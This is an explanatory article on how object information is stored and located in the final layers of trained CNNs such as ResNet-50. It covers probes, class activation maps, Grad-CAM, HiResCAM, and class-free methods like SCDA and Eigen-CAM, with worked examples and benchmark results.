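# Locating object information in the top layers of a trained convolutional network: saliency maps, region selection, linear readouts and distributed representation

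## What is in the top layers of a trained CNN, and what does it mean for object information to be stored there?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network that processes an image mainly by sliding small grids of learned weights across it. The visual cortex, where each neuron responds to a limited patch of the visual field, partly inspired the design. CNNs became the standard tool for image classification, which means giving a photograph one label from a fixed list. They remain common, though transformers, a newer design, have replaced them in some uses.

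A CNN classifier typically ends in a small grid of numbers, from which it computes the score for every label. If a photograph shows a dog in one corner and the network labels it "dog", something about the dog must have reached the grid. Researchers have looked for this information by drawing importance maps, deleting parts of the grid, and training simple predictors on its contents. People use the phrase "the information is here" to make at least four different claims, and what these methods can establish depends on the claim.

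### From a photograph to 1,000 class scores

A convenient example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained their networks on 1.28 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, in 1,000 classes.

The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in total. The first layer has 64 filters, each with a 7 × 7 grid of weights for each colour. A convolution lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products to get one number. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. A function called a ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

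For one image, a convolutional layer outputs a feature map, which is a block of numbers with C channels over a grid of H × W cells. Each channel is a learned feature with one value at every cell, so each cell, or position in the grid, holds a vector of C numbers. After the first layer of ResNet-50, the grid has 112 × 112 cells and 64 channels. The grid then shrinks to 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells, while the number of channels grows to 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The last feature map has 49 cells with 2,048 numbers each, or 100,352 numbers in total.

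Most of the layers in between come in blocks of three convolutions, and each block adds its result to its own input. The first and last convolutions have 1 × 1 filters, which mix the channels within a cell. The middle one has 3 × 3 filters, which bring in values from neighbouring cells. A cell's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect it, therefore grows with depth. It is 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer. In the last feature map, it is far larger than the 32 × 32 pixel tile each cell would cover if the map's 7 × 7 grid were laid over the photograph. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells also overlap, which is why Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, warns that the cells are not strictly independent pieces of evidence.

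Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the 49 cells, which gives one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. The output layer has 2,048 weights for each class. To compute a class's score, or logit, it multiplies each average by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 class scores into probabilities.

### Why the late layers are the usual place to look

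Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced Grad-CAM, a widely used method for drawing heat maps, expected the last convolutional layers to offer "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". Some evidence supports both parts of that claim.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied an older network with five convolutional layers and two more layers before its output layer. They measured how mixed the object classes were among the cases in which a filter responded above a threshold. The classes became less mixed from layer 1 to layer 7. They also used the features of one layer at a time to classify photographs containing 20 kinds of object. Mean average precision, a score out of 100, was 24.4 for the first layer, 65.6 for the fifth and 74.3 for the seventh.

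Later layers retain less spatial detail. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the usual late grids as 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, compared with 56 × 56 in shallower layers, whose channels respond to edges and textures and produce noisy maps that separate the classes poorly. In ResNet-50, the last feature map can show a location only to the nearest of its 49 cells. The smooth outlines in published heat maps come from interpolation.

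After the convolutional layers, older networks have fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell. These layers still hold much of the information about place, so Selvaraju and colleagues overstate the loss when they describe spatial information as lost there. In *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) took the first fully connected layer of such a network, which is 4,096 numbers with no grid, and fitted weighted sums of those numbers to local facts about the photograph. The sums predicted where the eyes, nose and mouth of a face were, and could even reconstruct a recognisable 46 × 46 pixel version of the original picture.

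### Four claims in one phrase

Separating the claims makes disagreements like this one easier to settle. Suppose someone points to a set of activations, perhaps one cell or a few channels, and claims that the dog's class is stored there.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Present | Can some decoder, however complicated, recover the class from these activations on new images? |
| Linearly readable | Can a weighted sum of these activations do it? |
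| Used by the network | Does changing this information, and nothing else, change the class scores? |
| Found nowhere else | Without these activations, does every decoder fail on what remains? |

Saying only that the last feature map "contains" the dog conveys very little. As Razavian and colleagues remark, the class and pose of an object are already in the raw pixels, since people can see them there. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can contain anything about the photograph that the pixels lacked. One decoder's failure to find the dog in the feature map wouldn't refute the claim either, because a better decoder might succeed.

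Training makes an object's class linearly readable. The pixels of a dog photo already contain the information needed to identify the dog, but no weighted sum of pixels will do so reliably, whereas a weighted sum of the activations in the last feature map will. A linear readout is any such sum that predicts a class. It can be the network's own output layer or a probe, which a researcher trains afterwards on frozen activations. A probe's success shows that the class can be read linearly from those activations, but its weights can be a poor guide to where the information is located.

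Whether the network uses the information is a separate question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction one of five principles for research on the inner workings of networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

In ResNet-50, swapping any two of the 49 cells in the last feature map leaves every channel average unchanged, so all 1,000 class scores stay the same too. The arrangement of the cells can be read from that feature map, but the network doesn't use it after that point. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) also tested earlier layers. Removing spatial information from the last 30% of layers reduced the accuracy of modern CNNs by around 1%, and removing it from the last half reduced accuracy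 by less than 7% on two sets of small images.

The output layer can leave another kind of information unused. It computes 1,000 scores as weighted sums of 2,048 averages, so the averages can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. A probe could read a property of the photograph from those directions with perfect accuracy, and the property would still have no influence on the answer.

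Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that whether probes can decode information from activations does not always match whether those activations affect the network's output. They trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. This type of network cuts the image into patches, keeps one vector (a token) for each patch, and gathers its answer in an additional summary token. They took the activations of one object from a run on an image with two objects and copied them into a run on an image with only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count from one to two, although probes recovered the count from such object tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens did not change the network's count.

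The experiment covers one model and 20 pairs of very simple images, and half of it does not carry over directly to a CNN. In the transformer's late layers, the object tokens can stop affecting the output because the summary token already holds the answer. ResNet-50 has no summary token. It averages all 49 cells with equal weight, so its design does not bypass any cell, though a pattern within a cell may go unused.

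The strongest claim is that the information is found nowhere else, and it is also the easiest to make by mistake when a heat map has one bright spot. Testing it requires checking the rest of the layer. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compared randomly chosen subsets of a layer's neurons with the whole layer in a ResNet-50. Many subsets did about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. In a version trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, a random 10% of the neurons gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full one, by a standard measure of similarity. The effect varied considerably with the training method and the task. Where it is strong, one can read the class from a chosen tenth of the neurons and also from most other tenths.

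Brains can behave similarly. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still decode the details of a task after excluding the individually selective neurons. Ablation means setting chosen activations to zero or another fixed value and measuring the change in the output. Hu and colleagues also note that when researchers ablate parts of a transformer, later parts sometimes compensate. A small drop in the output can therefore mean that a copy existed elsewhere, that later layers made up for the loss, or that the network never relied on the ablated part.

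### Two senses of "distributed"

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition of a distributed representation. Each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities, whereas in a local representation each entity has its own computing unit. This definition can be read in several ways. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports an analysis by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who distinguished representations that merely extend over many units from superposed ones, in which different items share the same units.

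Information about an object can be spread over a feature map in two ways, because the map's units differ by cell and by channel. It is spread over positions if the same information can be found in many cells, including cells away from the object. It is spread over channels if a joint pattern in many channels carries the class, but no single channel or small group of channels does.

The smallest example needs a 2 × 2 grid, two channels called A and B, and a photograph with a dog in the top-left corner. Each table entry gives the value of A, then B.

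| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local in both senses | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Spread over positions only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Spread over channels only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Spread over both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the top two rows, channel A responds only to dogs. In the bottom two rows, "1, 1" stands for a dog, "1, 0" for a cat and "0, 1" for a fox. A value of 1 in channel A could then mean either a dog or a cat, so identifying a dog requires both channels. A linear readout can do this by adding A and B and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5.

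If we keep only the bottom-right cell, the dog stays identifiable in the rows where it was spread over positions and is lost in the others, regardless of how it was spread over channels. If we keep only channel A instead, the dog stays identifiable in the top two rows and becomes ambiguous in the bottom two, regardless of position. Evidence about one kind of spread is therefore not evidence about the other. The row with spread over channels only also fits a phrase that Hinton and colleagues used for their scheme, "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

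A dog that filled the whole photograph would also activate all four cells, each responding to a different part of the dog. This would not count as information spread over positions, because the definition used here requires information in cells away from the object.

Pooling hides the difference. Four cells with values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as four cells that each have a value of 1. Someone who studies only the pooled vector can therefore learn about channels but not positions. Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, call a code distributed when no single feature separates the classes but a group of features does. They contrast it with "grandmother cells", features that fire strongly for every member of one class and for nothing else. Before testing for either, they reduced a 6 × 6 grid with 256 channels to the largest value in each channel, so by "distributed" they mean distributed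 across channels.

Spreading information across channels protects it from damage only if there are more channels than the distinction needs. LibreTexts links extended representations to resistance to damage, since losing one unit among many does little harm. In the toy code above, however, deleting channel B causes every dog to be read as a cat.

### Saliency maps, and why gradients can mislead

A saliency map gives every pixel, or every cell, a number for its importance to some output, usually one class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) set the pattern by using the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network's score is more complicated, so the derivative serves as a local substitute for the weight. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026)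 still explains a bright pixel in a saliency map as one where a small change would most change the prediction. Grad-CAM applies the same idea to a late feature map, using averaged derivatives as weights for the channels.

A gradient map can mislead because it measures only the effect of a small change in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the output of 1 is due entirely to x, since the output at x = 0 is 0. But the function has saturated, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant.

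This happens in real networks too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, brightened 30 ImageNet photographs in steps from black to full brightness and recorded the output of GoogLeNet, another CNN. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class had levelled off by the time the image reached a fifth of its full brightness. The class scores before the softmax flattened as well, so the softmax was not the only cause. In one photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking out those areas raised the probability of "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966. Blanked images are unnatural, which can be a reason to distrust a fall in the score, but here the score did not fall.

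Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) write in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that gradients "measure local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution". Gradient-free saliency methods use only activations and forward passes, for example by masking part of the image and recording the new score. This removes the problem of vanishing gradients but does not make a map faithful. Hu and colleagues caution that saliency methods can produce compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the network's computation.

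In a network like ResNet-50, though, the last part of the path, from the final feature map to a class score, doesn't saturate, because it consists only of an average and a weighted sum. For every photograph, the derivative of the score with respect to a channel at any cell is that channel's output weight divided by 49, so one can divide the score exactly among the 49 cells.

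## How does a linear output layer turn the last feature map into a map of class evidence?

ResNet-50 averages the 49 cells of its last feature map and then applies the output layer. Applying the output layer to each cell and then averaging the results gives the same class score, but also produces a separate score for each cell. Arranged on the grid, these 49 scores form a class activation map (CAM), which shows each cell's contribution to that class's score. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and its name.

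### Why the cell scores average to the image's score

Let h₁ to h_N be the vectors in the N cells, each with one value per channel. Let w be the output layer's weights for one class and b the constant for that class. The expression w · h stands for the weighted sum of the values in h. The network computes:

class score = w · [(h₁ + … + h_N) / N] + b

Weighting a sum gives the same result as weighting each term and then summing, so w can move inside the average. So can b, because the mean of N copies of b is b:

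class score = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · h_N + b)] / N

Each term w · h_i + b is a cell score, the score the whole image would get if every cell held the vector h_i. ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes, so one forward pass yields 1,000 maps of 49 cell scores each, without derivatives or further training.

Zhou and colleagues defined the map as w · h_i, summed the cells instead of averaging them, and set b to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. These choices change a map's scale and overall level but not the relative sizes of the differences between cells.

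### A strong cell can lose to a weak average

In a small example, the grid has four cells and three channels. Class A has weights 2, −1 and 0, class B has weights 0, 0 and 1, and both constants are zero.

| | Channel values | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 4, 0, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Cell 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell 4 | 0, 4, 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Mean | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |

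The bottom row is the same whether the weights are applied before or after averaging. Applying A's weights to the average vector gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, which is also the mean of A's cell scores, 8, 0, 0 and −4. The network labels the image B, although the highest cell score belongs to A.

Averaging dilutes the evidence for A. Cell 1 scores 8 for A but adds only 8 / 4 = 2 to the image's score, and cell 4 subtracts 1. Class B never scores above 2, but its score is positive in every cell. A larger grid dilutes the evidence for a small object even more. If one of 49 cells scores 8 for a class and the rest score zero, the class score is about 0.16, and a class that scores 0.2 in every cell will beat it.

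The feature map can therefore contain evidence for the right class even when the network gives the wrong label. Karjauv found that when the network misclassified a hard photograph, the right class often still ranked first in at least one cell.

Training can partly compensate for dilution by giving larger weights to channels that respond in only a few cells. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) gives the example of a bird photograph. One channel responds to the head and another to the body, with similar peak values of 64.7 and 59.2. The head is small, so its channel averages only 2.5, compared with 9.9 for the body channel. The learned weights are 0.04 for the head channel and 0.01 for the body channel, so the two add almost the same amount to the class score, 0.100 and 0.099.

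In the map, the head channel peaks at 64.7 × 0.04, or about 2.6, and the body channel at about 0.6. The two channels contribute equally overall, but the head's contribution is concentrated in a few cells while the body's is spread thinly over many. Judging the channels only by their brightest points would therefore make the head seem more than four times as important as the body.

### Which networks allow an exact split

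The derivation relies on a plain average followed by a weighted sum, and ResNet-50 has both. The map divides up the class score for "dog" but not its probability, because the softmax function isn't linear and mixes in the scores of all the other classes.

The equality does not hold under global max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each channel. In the four-cell example, max pooling would produce the vector 4, 4, 2, and A would score higher, 4 to 2. A's score of 4 is neither the mean nor the largest of its cell scores, because the pooled vector combines a value from cell 1 with one from cell 4.

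Some networks skip pooling and feed the whole feature map into a single linear layer, which has a separate weight for every channel at every cell. With a feature map the size of ResNet-50's, that would mean 100,352 weights per class instead of 2,048. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that the score still splits exactly into contributions from each cell if one multiplies each cell's values by that cell's own weights. But the cells no longer share one set of weights, so the same vector could count for a class in one corner and against it in another.

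Grad-CAM goes wrong on such a network because it averages each channel's weights over the grid before applying them. Suppose a channel has the value 2 in two cells, with a weight of 3 in the first and −1 in the second. The cells contribute 6 and −2 to the score. Grad-CAM uses the average weight of 1 and credits each cell with 2, so it highlights a cell that lowered the score. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM instead multiplies the value in each cell by that cell's own weight. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, every cell has the same weights, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map apart from a constant factor.

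The exact split fails when the head, meaning everything after the last feature map, has several layers with a ReLU between them. If two cells send 3 and −3 to a ReLU, averaging first gives an output of 0, but applying the ReLU first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. One can still run a nonlinear head on each cell separately, but as Karjauv notes, the resulting scores no longer decompose the image's score exactly. The head may respond to a combination of features that exists only after pooling, such as an ear from one cell and a tail from another.

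### The first test on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only on image labels could locate objects. They modified AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet to fit the derivation. In each, they removed the layers near the end, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, and finished with global average pooling and a linear output layer. They also removed some of the later convolutional layers to keep the grid finer, which increased GoogLeNet's grid, for example, from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells. They then trained the networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with class labels but no boxes around the objects.

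The changes usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell further, but adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the loss.

To get a box from a map, they kept the areas with values above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. They did this for each of the network's five most likely classes. Under the benchmark's top-5 rule, an answer is correct if at least one of the five guesses names the right class and its box sufficiently overlaps the true box. Usually, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together.

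| Network and method | Trained on boxes? | Top-5 localisation error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with CAM, extra box rules | No | 37.1% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM, standard boxes | No | 42.9% |
| Gradient saliency maps | No | 46.4% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

The paper mainly compares CAM's 37.1% error with the 34.2% error of a fully supervised network, which was trained on boxes. This small gap makes CAM look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the supervised network is the older AlexNet, and a supervised GoogLeNet had an error of only 26.7%. Second, the 37.1% depends on a rule that selects a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues adopted this rule because it improved results on the validation images, which have box labels. Without it, CAM's error was 42.9%.

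Even so, the maps carried information about location that nobody had supplied in training. A finer grid made localisation more accurate. On the validation images, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original, although the original classified better.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the rebuilt GoogLeNet with max pooling. It classified about as well, but its localisation error was higher, at 45.3%. Their explanation is that under max pooling the network needs to find only one distinctive part of an object, whereas under average pooling every further part it finds raises the score.

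### How much of the localisation score came from the map?

CAM became the starting point for weakly supervised object localisation, the task of finding objects after training on image labels alone. Its boxes tended to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head. Researchers later tried to widen the maps, often by hiding the strongest parts during training. Published top-1 accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

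Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that this progress was illusory. One cause was the threshold that turns a map into a box. A method that spreads its map more widely may get better boxes at a threshold of 20% only because that value suits it, while CAM would do equally well at another. Researchers had also tuned thresholds and training settings using box labels, sometimes those of the test images, so their supposedly weakly supervised methods relied on location labels to differing degrees.

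Choe and colleagues also show that image labels alone aren't always enough to determine where an object ends. Photographs of ducks contain more water than duck feet. Suppose a patch of water is better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch with feet. Even a map that ranked every patch perfectly by this evidence would then put water above feet, so no threshold could include the feet and leave out the water. More photographs of water without ducks would help by weakening the link between water and the label.

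For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave every method the same small set of images with boxes for tuning (10 per class on ImageNet). They tried 30 random settings for each method on three CNNs. They gave each method the true class and scored its boxes at whichever threshold worked best on the test images. They added two simple baselines. One places a smooth blob at the centre of every photograph, and the other trains a model directly on the few images with boxes.

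| Box accuracy, mean of three CNNs | ImageNet | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| Blob at the centre | 52.5% | 59.7% |
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Later method with the highest mean (a different one for each collection) | 63.8% | 70.8% |
| Trained on the tuning boxes | 66.3% | 92.0% |

None of the five later methods beat CAM by more than 0.3 points on ImageNet, averaged over the three CNNs. The centre baseline casts more doubt on CAM itself, because it reaches more than four-fifths of CAM's accuracy without using the image, and CAM adds only the remaining 11 points. The baseline does well because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a large object there is easy to locate by guessing the centre.

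The result depends on how many boxes are available. The model trained on boxes needed 8 to 10 labelled images per class to overtake CAM on ImageNet, but only one or two on the birds. Choe and colleagues conclude that someone with a few boxes should probably train on them, and that CAM is worthwhile when there are none.

The same group (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) later revised the score in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* to average over looser and stricter overlap requirements. CAM's mean on ImageNet was then 62.4%, against 48.9% for the centre baseline and 65.6% for the model trained on boxes. CAM's lead over the centre baseline was larger than under the earlier score, but it still trailed the box-trained model.

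These figures still overstate the accuracy CAM would have in practice, because a user without box annotations can't pick the best threshold or model version. According to *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM's box accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 ranges from about 46% to 64% depending on how one selects the model.

Some of CAM's errors in drawing boxes come from the output weights and the threshold rule. Bae and colleagues found that channels with negative weights for a class often respond inside the object, where they lower the map's values on its less distinctive parts. A dog's body, for instance, may activate a channel that has a positive weight for "cat" and a negative weight for "dog". Setting the threshold as a fraction of the map's maximum shrinks the box further when many channels peak in the same few cells. To map the object's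 extent, Bae and colleagues set negative weights to zero and base the threshold on a percentile instead of the maximum. This improved the boxes, but the resulting map no longer adds up to the class score, so it represents the network's computation less accurately.

Eshghi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2026 review of 57 papers on CAM-style methods. A map can overlap an object well even when the network relied on the background, while a map that correctly shows this reliance will get a poor localisation score. They describe the original CAM as the field's founding method, limited to networks with the right final layers. Researchers have since extended the idea to other CNNs and to transformers, but they still use different thresholds and test procedures. Eshghi and colleagues therefore recommend that each paper report its layer, normalisation, threshold and any outside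 data, among other details.

### What an exact map leaves open

For one class and one photograph, the map divides the whole class score among the cells, with the bias b shared equally by choice. Setting one cell's vector h_i to zero in the last feature map changes the class score by exactly −(w · h_i) / N, but covering part of the photograph can change many cells at once.

The coloured maps in papers usually lack this property. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that the usual display steps drop negative values and divide by the maximum. In the four-cell example, A's scores of 8, 0, 0 and −4 become 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the evidence against A disappears. B's four scores of 2 all become 1. Cell 1 now looks equally strong for both classes, although it scores 8 for A and 2 for B.

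Even before these steps, part of a single-class map is arbitrary. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding 4 to every class score doesn't change the probabilities. If the map includes b, A's cell scores become 12, 4, 4 and 0. Dividing by the maximum then puts cells 2 and 3 at a third of full brightness, where before they were blank. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that class scores are a poor basis for an explanation. Rescaling each map from its minimum to its maximum removes this particular problem.

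Adding the same set of weights to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can alter the shape of the maps. If we add 1 to both classes' weights for the second channel, the image's scores become 2 for A and 3 for B, so B's score is still higher by 1. But B's cell scores change from 2, 2, 2 and 2 to 2, 2, 2 and 6. Two networks that always give the same probabilities can therefore have different maps for B, one flat and one with a bright cell.

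Subtracting one class's map from another's avoids both problems. In the example, A minus B gives 6, −2, −2 and −6 before and after either change, and the mean, −1, is the margin by which A loses. The difference map shows only which cells favoured A over B. Finer-CAM, a method reviewed by Eshghi and colleagues, compares a class with a similar one in this way. It improved localisation on photographs of birds and cars, where similar classes share most of their features.

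Kim and colleagues change the network instead. Their method, CALM, trains it to estimate, for each cell, the probability that the image belongs to a given class and that the decisive evidence is in that cell. These probabilities add up to the probability of the class, so the map has a clear meaning, but classification accuracy drops somewhat.

All of these maps assign evidence to cells in the last feature map, and the derivation of CAM does not involve pixels. Zhou and colleagues mark places in the photograph by enlarging the map to the size of the image and laying it on top. This treats each cell's evidence as if it came from the pixels directly beneath it. But a cell's receptive field extends far beyond those pixels, so the score of 8 in cell 1 could depend on something in another part of the photograph.

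## Can the object's region be found without naming a class?

A class activation map needs a class because it combines the channels using that class's weights. This is a drawback if the network mislabels the image, if the object belongs to none of the network's 1,000 classes, or if the network was trained without labels. Several methods therefore use only the activations in a late feature map to find the object, on the assumption that an object produces stronger activity than its background.

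### Adding up the channels

The simplest approach is to give every channel the same weight. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, did this to help find photographs of the same bird species or car model. Their method, SCDA, starts from the last feature map of VGG-16, an older CNN with 512 channels in that layer, and returns a set of cells:

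1. Add up the 512 channel values at each cell.
2. Keep the cells whose sum is above the mean for the grid.
3. Of these, keep only the largest connected group.

They added up the channels because single channels were unreliable. One responded to the tail of one bird and the head of another. A second responded to a German shepherd's head, but only to background in a photograph of a cockapoo. They reasoned that a place where many channels respond at once is more likely to be part of an object.

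To test this, they drew a box around the selected cells and scored it by the usual overlap rule. They had trained the network only on ImageNet and used no labels or boxes from the test collections.

| Correct boxes | SCDA | SCDA without step 3 | Earlier unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.8% | 45.2% | 69.4% |
| Dogs | 78.9% | 68.7% | 36.2% |
| Aircraft | 94.9% | 59.8% | 42.1% |
| Cars | 91.0% | 79.4% | 93.1% |

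The bird images come from the CUB dataset, on which CAM scored 68.8% in tests by Choe and colleagues. The networks and settings differed, but SCDA was competitive with CAM without using a class.

The middle column shows how often the background is bright too. Without step 3, the box must enclose every bright patch in the photograph. This hurt the results most for birds and aircraft, which usually fill less than half of the photograph. Step 3 helps only if the object forms a larger group of cells than any bright patch of background.

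*LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) averages the channels at each cell, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, without applying a threshold. In ResNet-50, this is equivalent to a CAM that weights all channels equally. Comparing it with Grad-CAM, which matches CAM in this network, therefore shows how much the class weights add.

The plain average and Grad-CAM were both tested on 11,294 photographs from ImageNet and 753 from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph had a single labelled class. On ImageNet, the brightest point fell on the object in 90.7% of cases for the plain average and 94.0% for Grad-CAM. On VOC, the figures were 91.2% and 90.8%. The class weights made little difference to how often the brightest point fell on the object, at least in photographs with one labelled class.

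Neither map was tightly confined to the object. On ImageNet, 45.9% of the plain average's brightness lay on the object, compared with 50.3% for Grad-CAM. Karjauv and Albayrak give no score for always guessing the centre of the image, so the maps may have succeeded partly because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

Two other ResNet-50 networks had learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph. When the test was repeated on them, the brightest point fell on the object in 92.1% and 89.9% of the ImageNet photographs. Objects can therefore stand out in a network's activity even if the network has never learned to name them.

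### Finding the strongest shared pattern

Equal weights are not the only option. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, derive the weights from the activations of the photograph itself:

1. Arrange the feature map as a matrix A, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel (49 × 2,048 in ResNet-50).
2. Find the channel weights v, with squares adding up to 1, that give the weighted sums Av the largest total of squares. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition (SVD) does this.
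3. Put the weighted sums back on the grid to form the map.

A pattern of channels can win in step 2 by being very strong in a few cells or by recurring in many. The second route can lead Eigen-CAM to different cells from those that averaging selects. Take a grid with four cells and three channels:

| | Channel values | Channel average | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
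| Cell 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cell 4 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |

The mean of the channel averages is 1.25, so averaging with a threshold keeps only cell 1. For Eigen-CAM, the weights 0, 0 and 1 give the four cells sums of 0, 3, 3 and 3, whose squares total 27. Weights of 0.71, 0.71 and 0 would pick out cell 1, but its sum would be 4.24, whose square is 18. No other weights give a total above 27, so Eigen-CAM highlights cells 2, 3 and 4.

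The same matrix could come from two different images. In one, cell 1 contains a dog and the other cells contain grass, so averaging locates the dog and Eigen-CAM locates the grass. In the other, a large dog fills cells 2 to 4 and cell 1 contains a colourful ball, so Eigen-CAM locates the dog.

Muhammad and Yeasin drew boxes from their maps for the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and compared the error with that of other methods.

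| Localisation error | Eigen-CAM | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.0% | 67.2% |
| VGG-16 | 47.7% | 57.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.3% | 60.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 55.3% | 48.3% |

The comparison is less favourable to Eigen-CAM than it looks. The Eigen-CAM paper takes CAM's figures from an earlier paper and explains that boxes were assessed there only where the network had predicted the right class, whereas its own figures cover every photograph. It also varies the threshold by network, between 5% and 15% of the maximum, which may have made the result look better. Even so, Eigen-CAM did worse than CAM on ResNet-101, the network in the table most similar to ResNet-50.

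Eigen-CAM did much worse when Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues retested it in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026). They measured "lift", the share of a map's brightness that falls on the target divided by the share of the image that the target covers, so a uniform map scores 1. On 1,401 VOC photographs, the median lift was 1.02 for Eigen-CAM and 1.53 for Grad-CAM. On 859 brain scans with tumours, it was 0.56 for Eigen-CAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM.

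Some of this failure may come from a reversed sign. If v solves step 2, so does −v, which turns the brightest cells into the darkest. When all activations are zero or positive, as after a ReLU, the right sign is easy to choose, because the weights in v can all be made positive. The networks in the retest allow negative activations, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did not correct the sign. When they corrected it in a related gradient-based map, the lift on VOC rose from 0.38 to 1.60.

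Subtracting each channel's mean first, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does when it applies principal component analysis (PCA) to activations, also makes the sign ambiguous. In the four-cell example, cell 1 then gets 3.9 and the others −1.3 each, or the same values with the signs flipped, so the map can highlight either the dog or the grass.

Even with the right sign, an Eigen-CAM map isn't tied to a particular class, because Eigen-CAM doesn't use the output layer. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced that layer's weights with random ones, Eigen-CAM's maps of 60 brain scans stayed exactly the same, while Grad-CAM's new maps had a correlation of only 0.33 with the old ones. Eigen-CAM's maps do depend on learned features, since their correlation with the originals fell to 0.54 and then 0.39 as the researchers randomised further layers. This counts against their conclusion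 that the maps largely reflect the structure of the image and not what the network learned.

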